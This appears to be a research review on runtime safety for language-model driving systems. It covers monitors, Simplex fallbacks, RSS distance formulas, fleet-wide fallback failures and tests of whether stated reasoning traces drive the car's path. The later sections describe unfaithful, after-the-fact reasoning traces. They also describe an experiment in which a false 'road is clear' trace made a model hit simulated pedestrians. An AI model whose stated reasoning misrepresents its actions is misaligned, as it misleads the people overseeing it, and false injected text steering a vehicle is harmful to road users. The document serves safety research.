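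Even if a language model is good at judging odd scenes, a gap in its knowledge can affect both how it drives and whether it recognizes that it should not drive. For example, a model that can't interpret an officer's gesture may also fail to detect that the officer is signaling.

A separate monitor helps less than it seems to if it is related to the model it monitors. Runwal and colleagues tested Cosmos-Reason1 as a monitor, and it belongs to the same family as the model from which NVIDIA built its driving model, Alpamayo. If a car used both, they might well be wrong about the same scenes because their training overlaps.

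Recognizing that a scene is odd is also different from recognizing that a particular system can't cope with it. Elhafsi and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor had no information about the weaknesses of the system it monitored. They also tested it on a robot arm that put blocks into bowls. The language model flagged 86% of the objects that people would expect to confuse the robot, such as a spatula with a square purple head among purple blocks, while an autoencoder flagged 51%. But the arm failed in about 30% of attempts even with no distracting object present, often for no visible reason, and common sense about the scene did not help predict those failures.

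A model is well calibrated if about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. The best evidence on the calibration of a driving VLA is indirect but discouraging. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) corrupted the camera images from 1,996 recorded driving scenes with noise, fog, darkness or glare before giving them to Alpamayo R1. The model's written explanations sounded just as sure as they did with the original images. In one typical failure, the model lost track of the car ahead and its explanation was that nothing critical needed attention, so someone who read only the explanation would have seen no sign of a problem.

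A change in the explanation was the useful signal. Priyadershi and Frtunikj raised an alarm whenever the explanation for the corrupted image differed from the one for the clean image, even by one word. They counted a case as unsafe if the planned path shifted by more than 5 meters. Their measure combines the offsets at all 64 points of the path, so a steady offset of about 0.6 meters is enough to count as unsafe. The alarm worked worst under the heaviest noise, when it was most needed, catching 63% of the unsafe cases with 27% false alarms. Under light noise, it caught 79% with 4% false alarms.

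The alarm can't run in a car in the form tested, because a car in fog has no clean copy of the image to compare with. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest, but have not yet tested, comparing explanations from one frame to the next. This would catch sudden changes, but the alarm would not go off if the model misread a scene in the same way from the start.

Engineers can measure the model's internal signals instead of relying on its words, as the distance and disagreement methods do. This removes the problem of confident prose, but the monitor still shares the model's blind spot. If the model has learned to represent "stop" and "go" gestures almost identically, the distance between those representations will be small. A monitor trained on different data, or a comparison between the cameras and another sensor such as lidar, is less likely to fail in the same scenes as the model.

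## Falling back safely when the model may be wrong

When a monitor raises an alarm, the car needs a reliable fallback. Long before language models, engineers handled controllers they couldn't fully trust, usually by keeping a simpler controller ready to take over.

### A simple controller behind a capable one

Supervising an untrusted controller while it runs is called runtime assurance, and the standard design for it is called Simplex. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes the design's three parts. A high-performance controller normally drives the vehicle, although nobody has proved it safe. A safe controller is far less capable and may only be able to stop the vehicle, but it is simple enough for engineers to verify. A safety monitor checks the vehicle's state and switches from the first controller to the second when necessary.

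Simplex suits language models because the safety argument doesn't depend on them. The system follows a model's proposed path only if the monitor accepts it. In Nesti and colleagues' version, the safe controller can also take over when a neural network misses its deadline.

Deciding when to switch to the safe controller is harder. A situation is recoverable if the safe controller could take over at that moment and keep the car safe from then on. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) formally requires that the car start in a recoverable situation and that, from every recoverable situation, the safe controller have at least one action that leads to another. The monitor can therefore leave the capable controller in charge only while every situation the car could reach before the monitor can next intervene is also recoverable.

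Suppose a car is traveling at 20 meters per second (45 mph) toward a stalled truck, and its safe controller brakes at 5 meters per second squared. Stopping takes 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 meters. But half a second passes before the monitor has run and the brakes have responded. The monitor has to allow for the worst the capable controller could do in that time, which is to speed up, say at 2 meters per second squared. The car would then cover 10.25 meters and reach 21 meters per second, and stopping from that speed takes another 44.1 meters. The monitor therefore has to switch to the safe controller about 54 meters from the truck, even if the capable controller was about to brake.

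If the monitor intervenes only when the truck is 30 meters away, the safe controller will still hit the truck at 10 meters per second, even with perfect and immediate braking. A monitor must therefore intervene before the model is proven wrong, because by the time there is proof, the safe controller may be unable to help. Some interventions will turn out to have been unnecessary, which is a real drawback of the design.

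### A formula for following distance

When the obstacle is a moving car, the monitor can also account for the distance that car needs to stop. The best-known rule for this comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a driver-assistance technology company, proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They point out that no car can guarantee it will never be in a crash, because a car boxed in by traffic on every side can't avoid a neighbor that swerves into it. RSS aims instead to ensure that the car never causes a crash, and it turns the legal idea of reasonable care into formulas that engineers can check.

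The minimum gap to the car ahead is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − v_L²/(2b_L),

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v* is the car's speed, *ρ* is its response time, *a* is the most it might accelerate during that time, and *b* is the braking it can count on afterwards. The speed of the car ahead is *v_L*, and *b_L* is the hardest it might brake. The first three terms are the 54 meters from the stalled-truck example, and the last term subtracts the distance the car ahead needs to stop.

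If both cars are traveling at 20 meters per second and the one ahead could brake at 8 meters per second squared, the last term is 25 meters and the minimum gap is about 29 meters. If the response time were two seconds, within the usual range for a VLM, the minimum gap would be about 77 meters. A car that had to wait for a VLM before braking would need to leave that much room in ordinary traffic, and other drivers would keep pulling into it.

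At a safe distance, the car may accelerate or brake freely within its limits, according to *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023). Below that distance, it must make a set "proper response". When the car is following another, this means braking until the gap is restored or the car has stopped, as Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety* (RSS) explains. A similar formula sets the safe sideways distance. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) notes that a situation counts as dangerous only when both distances are too short, since otherwise a car would have to brake for everything in the next lane. Slides published by NIST, the US standards agency, show RSS as a "checker" that accepts or replaces the proposals of an AI-based planner, which is another Simplex arrangement.

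The guarantee depends on the formula's inputs. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) stresses that RSS needs correct measurements, and that a single worst-case setting won't work because safe distances on an icy hill and on dry pavement are so different. Snow can reduce a car's braking to about 2 meters per second squared. If the car ahead could still brake at 8, perhaps because its stretch of road is clear of snow, the minimum gap in the example grows to nearly 100 meters. If snow limits both cars equally, the gap is only about 20 meters, less than on a dry road. The formula is easy to compute, but someone must still decide what to assume about the other car's tires and the road under them.

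### Inside the limits and in the wrong place

A car can keep all of these distances and still go somewhere it shouldn't. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the Waymo that drove through the Los Angeles arrest came too close to another vehicle. An RSS checker would probably not have intervened, because its formulas have no term for a police operation.

Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested safety monitors in a highway simulator. They gave the car faulty high-level commands, such as ones sending it into a restricted zone or past a required checkpoint, and ran each safety method 108 times. A Simplex monitor that checked for collisions and road departures detected none of the faults, and the car entered a restricted zone in 31% of runs, the same share as with no monitor. Tsai and Hariri's own monitor predicted where each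 command would lead and checked that against the mission's rules before allowing it. Violations fell to 15%, and the share of successful missions rose from 44% to 73%.

Their monitor had a map of the restricted zones, but a new crime scene isn't on any map when the first police car arrives. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends using foundation models as assistants, with a separate check on their outputs, wherever engineers can formally specify what is correct. This is good advice for following distances, but nobody has a formal specification for an officer's gesture or a street full of police cars. In those cases, a part of the system that can interpret the scene has to help choose the fallback. Researchers have tried several ways of giving a language model that role without making the car's immediate safety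 depend on it.

### Keeping the options open while the model thinks

In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024), Sinha and colleagues let a language model choose the fallback and designed the controller to account for the model's delay. Their system, AESOP, starts with a list of recovery regions, which are places where the robot can safely remain. These might be a parking lot and an open field for a delivery drone, or a shoulder and a side street for a car.

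Many times a second, AESOP plans a path to the robot's goal and a path to each available recovery region. When a fast detector reports something unusual, a slower language model determines whether it matters and which region to use. While the model runs, the robot follows a stretch of path that all the recovery plans share. If the model needs at most *K* time steps to answer, the recovery plans must be identical for the first *K* steps so that the robot can still follow whichever one the model chooses. In practice, this usually makes the robot slow down.

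In all 500 simulated drone flights with AESOP, the drone reached the region the model had chosen. An earlier planner that kept fallbacks available but did not account for the model's delay succeeded in 23% of flights, and a planner that searched for a recovery path only after the alarm succeeded in 15%. Most of the benefit came from planning for the delay, since the earlier planner already had fallback paths.

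Sinha and colleagues also proved that if a recovery plan exists at the start, at least one will always exist, and that the robot will reach the region the model picks within a fixed time. The proof assumes that the robot moves as its equations predict and that the model's answer arrives within *K* steps. The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds for an answer, but in real queries from a drone's onboard computer, GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 took 18.9. Newer models may be faster, but a team would still have to set *K* from the slowest answers it expects. It would also have to decide what happens when an answer is slower still, a problem Sinha and colleagues leave to future work.

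The proof also doesn't cover whether the model chooses well. In a separate test with written descriptions of scenes facing an air taxi, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones. Someone also has to make sure that the recovery regions are safe. An engineer might well list a church parking lot as a recovery region, but the one in Atlanta where a Waymo pulled over was flooded.

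### Letting the model set the margins

The language model can have a more modest role, classifying the conditions while a conventional controller does the driving. *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a VLM to adjust the RSS distances. Every two seconds, the model labels the road surface (dry, wet or snow), weather, time of day and street lighting from the front-camera image. A table converts the surface label into a friction value, *μ*, of 0.8, 0.4 or 0.2. The other labels give a visibility score, and poor visibility increases the following distance. The controller runs 20 times a second with the latest values, so it never waits for the model.

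Friction also limits how hard the car can brake and steer at the same time. If *a_x* is the acceleration along the road and *a_y* the acceleration sideways, the controller must keep

√(a_x² + a_y²) ≤ μg,

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A car that uses most of its grip in a bend has little left for braking, so the controller slows down before the bend when the model reports snow.

In the main test, a car ahead braked hard to a stop. Each method had 18 simulated runs per condition, and a run counted as a success if the autonomous car stayed in its lane and stopped at a safe distance.

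| Controller | Dry, clear day | Wet, rainy night | Snow, clear night |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety margins | 100% | 50% | 6% |
| An earlier VLM-guided controller | 100% | 78% | 50% |
| Margins fixed for a dry road | 100% | 94% | 50% |
| Margins set by the VLM | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A formal safety model bounds the car's motion at all times, as Yang and colleagues say, but those bounds come from the VLM's labels. A car whose VLM mistook snow for dry pavement would drive with dry-road margins, and half of the runs with those margins failed, as the third row shows. With these friction values, stopping from 20 meters per second takes about 25 meters on a dry road and 102 meters on snow.

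After fine-tuning, the model named the surface correctly in 99.4% of test images. At one image every two seconds, it would still mislabel the surface about every six minutes if errors were evenly spread. Most errors would probably last only until the next image, but the model could keep mislabeling an unfamiliar surface for as long as the car is on it. The test images also came from the same simulator as the training images. Before fine-tuning, the model got all four labels right in only 42.5% of the test images.

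The fixed labels make the model's output easy to check, but they leave out most unforeseen situations. The nearest label for the flooded road in San Antonio is "wet", which would make the car leave more room and keep going. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that situations outside their categories would need richer descriptions. An engineer could reduce the harm from wrong labels by letting the model tighten the limits freely but requiring confirmation from a second source, such as wheel-slip measurements, before it relaxes them.

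### When the monitor and the model are wrong together

RSS and AESOP both assume that the car knows where things are. Bansal and colleagues deal with failures of that assumption by giving the safety layer its own obstacle detector. The detector uses lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and simple geometry instead of a neural network. It is guaranteed to find an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if

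y ≥ kx + b,

where *k* and *b* (which here has nothing to do with braking) depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If *k* were 0.02 and *b* were 0.2 meters, for example, the detector would be sure to find a one-meter-tall object only within 40 meters. The car in the stalled-truck example needs 54 meters to stop, so it would be going too fast for the guarantee to hold.

An earlier version of this design, Perception Simplex, was safe but overly cautious. It had no lane information, so it could make an emergency stop for an object beside the road. *Synergistic Simplex* lets the safety layer use the neural network's lane markings to judge which obstacles matter. Safety engineers normally forbid this, because an error in the untrusted network can then spread to the safety layer that is supposed to catch it.

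Bansal and colleagues determine which outputs the safety layer may borrow by drawing the software as a graph, with an arrow from each function to those that depend on it. The safety layer may use a function's output if no path of arrows connects that function with the neural obstacle detector in either direction. The researchers exclude functions upstream of the detector because a fault in a shared image-processing step, for instance, can make both the neural network and the safety layer miss the same truck. They also exclude downstream functions, which would create loops that the proof doesn't handle.

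The proof also requires that the sensors work, the obstacles are stationary or moving away, and the lane markings are correct. It covers whether an obstacle exists but not what the obstacle is, so a police officer counts only as something to avoid hitting.

Tests of the design made the neural network miss a parked obstacle, with ten runs for each setup. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car crashed every time with the neural network alone, while Perception Simplex and the new design both prevented every crash by stopping the car. When the obstacle was in the next lane, the car finished its route in one of ten runs with Perception Simplex and seven of ten with the new design. In a separate test, the safety layer reported the missed obstacle to the planner before taking over, and the planner found a way around it in 29 of 39 runs.

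The weak point is the definition of "independent". Lane detection and obstacle detection can be independent in the graph, with neither using the other's output, and still fail together when low sun degrades the images from the cameras they share. Bansal and colleagues agree that their design is riskier than Perception Simplex when both functions fail, and they exclude that case from the guarantee. However, it may be the most likely case in an unforeseen situation.

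Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the driving model proposes something unsafe once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one unsafe proposal in 1,000. If the two kinds of error are independent, an unsafe proposal gets through once in a million hours. Now suppose that a tenth of the unsafe proposals come from a perception error that also blinds the monitor. The rate per hour becomes

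0.001 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0001,

or about once in 10,000 hours. For a fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day, that is the difference between one unsafe action a month and three a day.

Making the monitor ten times better at catching the other errors would barely change this result, since nearly all the remaining risk comes from the 10% of errors that the monitor shares with the model. Reducing that share to 1% would cut the rate to about once in 90,000 hours. A team with a limited budget should therefore probably spend it on a different sensor or a different kind of detector before further tuning its existing monitor. It also needs to measure how often the model and the monitor fail together, which it can't learn from testing each separately, even if both do well.

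### Interventions that make the driving worse

A monitor can also do harm when the model is right. *Causal Scene Narration* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about the text that a driving model receives. Its method combines separate notices, such as "turn left" and "watch for pedestrians", into a connected instruction, such as to turn left but yield to the pedestrian first. The paper also tests two kinds of monitor with LMDrive, a research model that drives in a simulator. The table gives average results for a fine-tuned version of LMDrive over five repetitions of 16 routes. The driving score combines the distance completed with penalties for infractions, and an infraction score of 1 means there were none.

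| Setup | Driving score | Route completed | Infraction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving model alone | 32.49 | 44.9% | 0.754 |
| With emergency braking | 22.02 | 33.7% | 0.658 |
| With a direction monitor | 33.17 | 44.5% | 0.787 |
| With connected text | 40.45 | 51.9% | 0.789 |
| With connected text and the direction monitor | 35.74 | 48.6% | 0.754 |

The emergency brake came on whenever the car was less than two seconds from a collision at its current speed, a common threshold in collision-warning systems. False alarms were so frequent that the car kept stopping and starting until the simulator flagged it as stuck. The car made less progress, and its infraction score also got worse, even though the brake was meant to improve safety.

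The direction monitor was supposed to hand control to a simpler driver if the model's path disagreed with a turn instruction or the car got stuck. It never did so in 96 logged runs, but adding it to the model with connected text still lowered the driving score by almost five points. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the software around the monitor, which limited steering to 80% of its range and the throttle to 90% at all times. They argue that the better text led the model to steer sharply around hazards and that the software cut those maneuvers short.

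This explanation is plausible, but the test wasn't repeated with the limits removed, and the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap slightly. Still, the result suggests that limits that seem harmless may not be. A steering cap that has no effect in ordinary driving may prevent the car from swerving sharply enough in an emergency. A team should test its monitor with the model that will be in the car, and test it again when that model improves.

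### When stopping is the dangerous choice

Simplex depends on the safe controller having a safe action to take. For cars this is usually stopping, though stopping isn't always safe. It can also be unsafe for some robots, such as a two-legged one that falls over when its motors cut out.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, then General Motors' driverless-car company. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Engineers whom Cruise hired to investigate found that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact. Pulling out of traffic is sensible after a minor side impact but dangerous when someone is under the car. Halting and pulling over can both be minimal risk maneuvers, and the software had to correctly identify what had just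 happened to choose between them. The misclassification led it to pull over and also left it with no indication that pulling over was wrong.

Many driverless cars can also ask a person for help. In remote assistance, a staff member looks at the car's camera images and answers a question or suggests a path, while the car usually keeps driving itself. Zoox used this to get its car out of the fire scene. But remote staff can be busy or wrong. In Austin, an agent wrongly told a Waymo that no school bus with active signals was in view.

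On December 20, 2025, a power failure turned off traffic signals across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm. According to the company, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The surge in requests created a backlog, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power failures so they could proceed with fewer checks.

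Such a backlog can grow quickly when one event affects every car at once, even if the company has twice the staff it needs on an average day. Suppose 20 people each take 30 seconds to answer a request. Together they can handle 40 requests a minute, and a normal day brings 20 a minute. If a blackout raises that to 60, the queue grows by 20 cars every minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next one to request help will wait five minutes in the middle of an intersection.

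The same thing can happen without any request to a human. In Wuhan, where Baidu runs a large robotaxi service, many robotaxis stopped in traffic at about the same time. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 makes an unplanned stop once in 1,000 hours. If the causes are unrelated, about one car stops each hour, and traffic can flow around it. If the cause is a shared server or a faulty update, all 1,000 cars might stop together once in 1,000 hours. The average rate is the same, but the cars stopped together may block ambulances and strand passengers all over the city.

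A safety analysis that looks at one car at a time will miss the risk of the whole fleet falling back at once. The team also has to ask what could cause that, how many stopped cars the streets can absorb, and what each car does if nobody answers its request for help. An onboard language model might settle many easy questions without a human, such as whether to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. That would shorten the queue for human help, but it would also return the decision to the component the fallback was meant to protect against. If every car runs the same model, they might all misread a blackout in the same way.

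## Checking whether the stated reasoning drives the action

A written reasoning trace may help engineers catch such a misreading. They can compare a statement like "The signal is dark, so I will treat this as a four-way stop" with the video, and a company can search thousands of traces for bad reasons before one leads to a crash. However, a trace is safety evidence only if it describes the scene accurately and the car's action depends on it.

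The second condition is easy to overlook. Suppose a car stops for a police officer in 50 test scenes and each time writes that an officer is stopping traffic. If it stopped because of the officer, the tests are some evidence that it will stop for an officer somewhere new. But perhaps it stopped because the car ahead had stopped, and the model mentioned the officer because traces in its training data mention officers. It might then drive past an officer when there is no car ahead. The videos, paths and traces from the 50 scenes would look the same either way.

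A trace is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the action. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves the driving. Writing out a trace can make a model drive better even if the text doesn't describe how the model chose its path. Tang and colleagues warn that when a separate component produces the action, the trace may be a rationalization added afterwards. NVIDIA's Alpamayo has such a component, a path generator that draws on the images as well as the trace. The training described in *Alpamayo-R1* shapes the trace but doesn't force the path generator to use it.

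### How to test a trace

One test is to edit the reasoning and hold the images fixed. An engineer might replace "An officer is stopping traffic, so I will wait" with "An officer is waving me on, so I will go" and see whether the path changes. Since a change of wording alone may move the path, the engineer also tries a paraphrase and subtracts its effect:

Δ = D(edited path, original path) − D(paraphrased path, original path).

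*D* is the distance between two paths. If the edit moves the path by 0.9 meters on average and the paraphrase moves it by 0.3, the change in meaning accounts for 0.6 meters.

Another test is to remove an object from the video and run the whole model again. If an engineer erases the officer and the trace still mentions one, the trace doesn't come from the video. If the trace changes and the path doesn't, the path probably didn't depend on the officer. If both change, the engineer still can't tell whether the trace affected the path, since the edit may have changed each one separately.

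The easiest test is to compare the maneuver stated in the reasoning trace with the vehicle's path. It needs no special access to the model and could run in a car. It shows whether the trace describes the path but not whether the trace caused it, since the two could match even if the trace had no effect.

### Four models and the same edits

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) used all three tests in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They tested ORION, two versions of Alpamayo (R1 and 1.5), and AutoVLA, which writes its reasoning and then its path as one sequence. The scenes came from 799 samples of DriveLM, a public driving dataset, and 349 events from NVIDIA's recorded drives.

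They edited each trace in five ways. Two edits removed its content, by deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length. The other three changed the decision, by having a language model rewrite it, negating it with a fixed template, or replacing it with a decision from another scene. To get a common scale, they also blanked each model's cameras and measured how far the path moved. The table gives the average effect of each edit, after subtracting the effect of a paraphrase, as a percentage of the effect of blanking the cameras.

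| Model and data | Deleted | Filler | Rewritten | Negated | From another scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA drives | 26% | 17% | 10% | 1% | 4% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | −1% | 4% | 1% |
| Alpamayo R1, NVIDIA drives | 7% | 1% | 15% | 3% | 2% |
| Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA drives | 0% | 3% | 19% | 18% | 14% |

Deleting the reasoning text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its content did. Rewriting the stated decision moved ORION's path no more than a paraphrase did. For Alpamayo 1.5, by contrast, deleting the text had almost no effect beyond that of a paraphrase, but all three changes to the stated decision moved the path, and the largest effect was 19.5%.

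Manalu and colleagues call this coupling weak. Editing the reasoning does move the path less than blanking the cameras, but blanking is a severe comparison because it removes the view of the road as well as the reason for the maneuver. It moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's path by 9.3 meters. If an edit changed "move 0.75 meters to the left" to "move 0.75 meters to the right", a model that followed the text exactly would shift its endpoint by 1.5 meters, only 16% of the blanking effect. Changing "stop" to "keep going" should move the endpoint by tens of meters. A percentage averaged over both kinds of edit therefore doesn't show how closely the model followed the text. It would help to know how far each path should have moved and whether it moved in the direction the edited text called for, which distance alone doesn't show.

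The object-removal test erased 425 objects that the models had cited as reasons, such as a stopped truck, and people checked the edited images. The new traces consistently dropped the missing object, which suggests that the traces depend on the images. But the paths did not always change with the traces. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, but its path stayed roughly the same.

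### When a bend in the road looks like a contradiction

The study compared the direction stated in each model's reasoning trace with the model's path. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes and in 66 of 74 scenes from NVIDIA's drives. Alpamayo 1.5's path did so in 71 of 155 scenes and R1's in 59 of 121, which is about the rate expected by chance.

But the test measures left and right from the direction the car is facing at the start, with no reference to the lane. On a bend, a car that follows its lane perfectly ends up to one side. The sideways distance is roughly

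s²/(2R),

where *s* is the distance traveled and *R* is the radius of the bend. A car at 10 meters per second covers 64 meters during Alpamayo's 6.4-second path. On a very gentle bend with a radius of one kilometer, it would end about two meters to the side, which is more than many nudges.

*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes a real case in which Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would nudge left to avoid a trash bin, and its path ended 6.58 meters to the right of its starting direction. The lane was bending right. Measured from the center of the lane, the car had moved from 0.96 meters right to 0.54 meters left. This matched the trace, but the endpoint test would count it as a contradiction.

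Bends in the road probably don't explain the whole result. A road is about as likely to bend left as right, so bends should push the agreement toward 50% but still leave a gap between the typical "left" path and the typical "right" path. For Alpamayo 1.5, the median endpoints of the two groups were only 0.01 meters apart. Part of the expected gap could have disappeared because a car that steers around an obstacle often returns to the middle of its lane before the path ends. Some traces may also be wrong about the path. Repeating the test with distances measured from the lane center, and with the furthest point as well as the endpoint, would resolve much of this uncertainty. Until then, 71 of 155 is a poor estimate of how often Alpamayo 1.5's stated reasoning contradicts its path.

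AutoVLA's high score also needs careful interpretation. Its "left" and "right" paths ended about seven meters apart on DriveLM, which suggests that many of them were proper turns, which a slight bend can't hide. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, such as to turn left, and the trace and the path can both follow it without either affecting the other. This would fit the editing test, in which changing AutoVLA's stated decision had little effect.

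### Knowing which things matter

A model can only give true reasons if it can tell which things in a scene affect its driving. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 7,285 questions about recorded street scenes in Boston and Singapore. At an intersection, for example, a green light is the reason a car proceeds. A pedestrian waiting at the curb has no effect now but would if they stepped out, and a parked van off to the side has no effect at all. The questions ask which of these roles each object plays, and what would change if, say, the light turned red.

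Cosmos-Reason-2, a general-purpose model not trained specifically to drive, scored highest of the 13 models, with 70.6% of its answers correct. About five-sixths of the questions are yes-or-no and the rest have four options, so guessing would score 45.8%. Four models scored below that, including Alpamayo 1.5 at 36.9%. Their scores must partly reflect a tendency to repeat one answer or a failure to answer in the required form, which the benchmark counts as wrong. Alpamayo was trained to write short driving traces, so its score probably understates what it can tell about a scene.

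Alpamayo's score is still 34 points below that of Cosmos-Reason-2, which Chembu and colleagues treat as its parent model. They suspect the gap comes from the reward NVIDIA used to make reasoning traces match driving paths, because it may discourage explanations that don't fit ordinary driving. This is a guess based on three driving models with different rewards, and nobody has tested it by retraining Alpamayo without the reward. If it is right, training a model's stated reasoning to match its path could also make that reasoning less informative about unusual scenes.

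Across the 13 models, accuracy in answering the questions had almost no correlation with accuracy in predicting paths. Telling a model that the scene was different often did not change its path either. ORION's path stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of such cases.

They also replaced the reasoning of four models in one scene, where a car accelerates through a green light. The substitute texts called for caution, emergency braking, faster acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. None had a visible effect on Alpamayo 1.5's path, even when the researchers hid the camera images and the car's past motion. The texts affected OpenREAD, another driving model, only when it had no camera images.

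One scene is very little evidence. The substitute text may also have had no effect on Alpamayo because a fault in the test software kept the text from reaching the path generator. OpenREAD's response shows that the substitution worked for that model, but no similar result shows that it worked for Alpamayo.

### Evidence that the words do steer the car

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) reached a very different conclusion about Alpamayo 1.5 in *VLADriveBench*. They replaced the reasoning text of three models in the CARLA simulator. They first fed each model's own text back through the substitution software and confirmed that the path did not change, so any later effect had to come from the new words.

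On an empty road, a sentence telling Alpamayo 1.5 to stop for a pedestrian shortened its planned path over two seconds by 35 centimeters, and one about a stationary car shortened it by 39 centimeters. A sentence saying that the road was clear lengthened it by 8 centimeters. The effects accumulated when the simulated car followed the new paths, and after 5.9 seconds with the text about the stationary car, it had covered 20 meters less than usual. Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether rewording a text without changing its meaning also changed the path. However, a general sensitivity to wording wouldn't explain why the texts about obstacles shortened the path and the text about a clear road lengthened it.

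ORION also responded to text, but not to its meaning. Shuffling the words of a trace that had made it slow down into nonsense produced almost the same effect. Repeating the word "depicts" over and over slowed it about twice as much. When the text described a pedestrian, an animal or a red light ahead, ORION drove faster.

Comparing only the traces with the driving would have reversed the ranking of the two models. ORION's stated intention to speed up or slow down matched its driving in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the scene and distance. Alpamayo 1.5's match rate fell as low as 13% as it approached a stopped car, mainly because it slowed to a crawl early and its traces kept including an intention to slow down when it had little speed left to reduce.

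A reasoning trace that influences how a car drives can cause a crash if the trace is false. The researchers placed an obstacle in the simulated road and repeatedly gave Alpamayo 1.5 a false description of the road as clear. The car had always stopped when the model used its own reasoning. With the false text, it hit a pedestrian near the curb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. It still stopped for a car that filled the lane. The false text could therefore override the camera input when the obstacle was as small as a pedestrian.

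A false reasoning trace can cause a crash if the car's path follows the trace. Otherwise it does no harm, but then even a true trace is no evidence about the driving. A designer could let the trace make the car more cautious but not less, though none of these experiments tested this.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj also found a strong link in the experiment that corrupted Alpamayo R1's camera images with noise, fog and lighting changes. The path shifted by 4.1 meters on average when the trace stayed the same, and by 21.8 meters, or 5.3 times as much, when it changed. Spread evenly over the path's 64 points, these totals would be offsets of about 0.5 and 2.7 meters.

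This shows that the trace and the path tend to change together, but not that one changes the other. Fog that hides the car ahead, for example, can affect both. Priyadershi and Frtunikj call the link correlational for this reason. They also found cases where the link was weak. Darkening the images changed 39% of the traces but raised the average path error by only 5 centimeters.

In a separate comparison, R1's path error was about 12% lower when it wrote a trace than when the researchers cut the trace off after one token. This is evidence that the reasoning is functional, and it is consistent with Manalu and colleagues' finding that deleting R1's trace changes its path. However, neither result shows that the path depends on the trace's content.

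### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Alpamayo version | Images | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manalu and colleagues | R1 and 1.5 | NVIDIA's recorded drives | The decision in the trace | Path moved by up to 19% of the blanking effect |
| Chembu and colleagues | 1.5 | One recorded street scene | The whole trace | No visible effect |
| Nguyen and colleagues | R1 and 1.5 | CARLA simulator | The whole trace | Path followed the meaning, much less in R1 |
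| Priyadershi and Frtunikj | R1 | NVIDIA's recorded drives, corrupted | The images | Trace and path changed together |

Part of the disagreement comes from differences between checkpoints, the trained versions of the model. Unlike the released R1, version 1.5 was trained with reinforcement learning that rewards a match between trace and path. The braking texts that shortened 1.5's path by 35 and 39 centimeters shortened R1's by only 4 and 7. Manalu and colleagues likewise found that R1 barely responded to two of the three changes of decision. Version 1.5 also has a stronger base model and more training data, according to Nguyen and colleagues, so the reward may not explain the whole difference. A team can't assume that a faithfulness result for one version holds for the next, even when the architecture is the same.

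The trace's influence also depends on the images. CARLA's graphics are unfamiliar to Alpamayo, which learned from real drives, so it probably gets less from the cameras and relies more on the text. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the sizes of their effects as upper limits. That seems right for ordinary driving, but an unforeseen situation is also unfamiliar to the model, so the true effect there may be closer to the upper limit. Consistent with this, OpenREAD followed the substitute reasons only after losing its camera images. If this holds generally, the trace has the most influence in the scenes where it is most likely to be wrong.

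Much of the remaining disagreement comes from how the studies measure the effect. In meters, the results of Manalu and colleagues and of Nguyen and colleagues are fairly close. Rewriting the decision moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's 6.4-second path by 2.1 meters more than a paraphrase did, and the braking texts shortened the path by over a third of a meter in two seconds. One study divides the change by the effect of blinding the model and concludes that the link between text and path is weak, while the other looks at the direction of the change and concludes that the link is strong. Both also find that ORION's path doesn't follow the meaning of its text. Only the single-scene test contradicts them on Alpamayo 1.5, and it is the weakest evidence.

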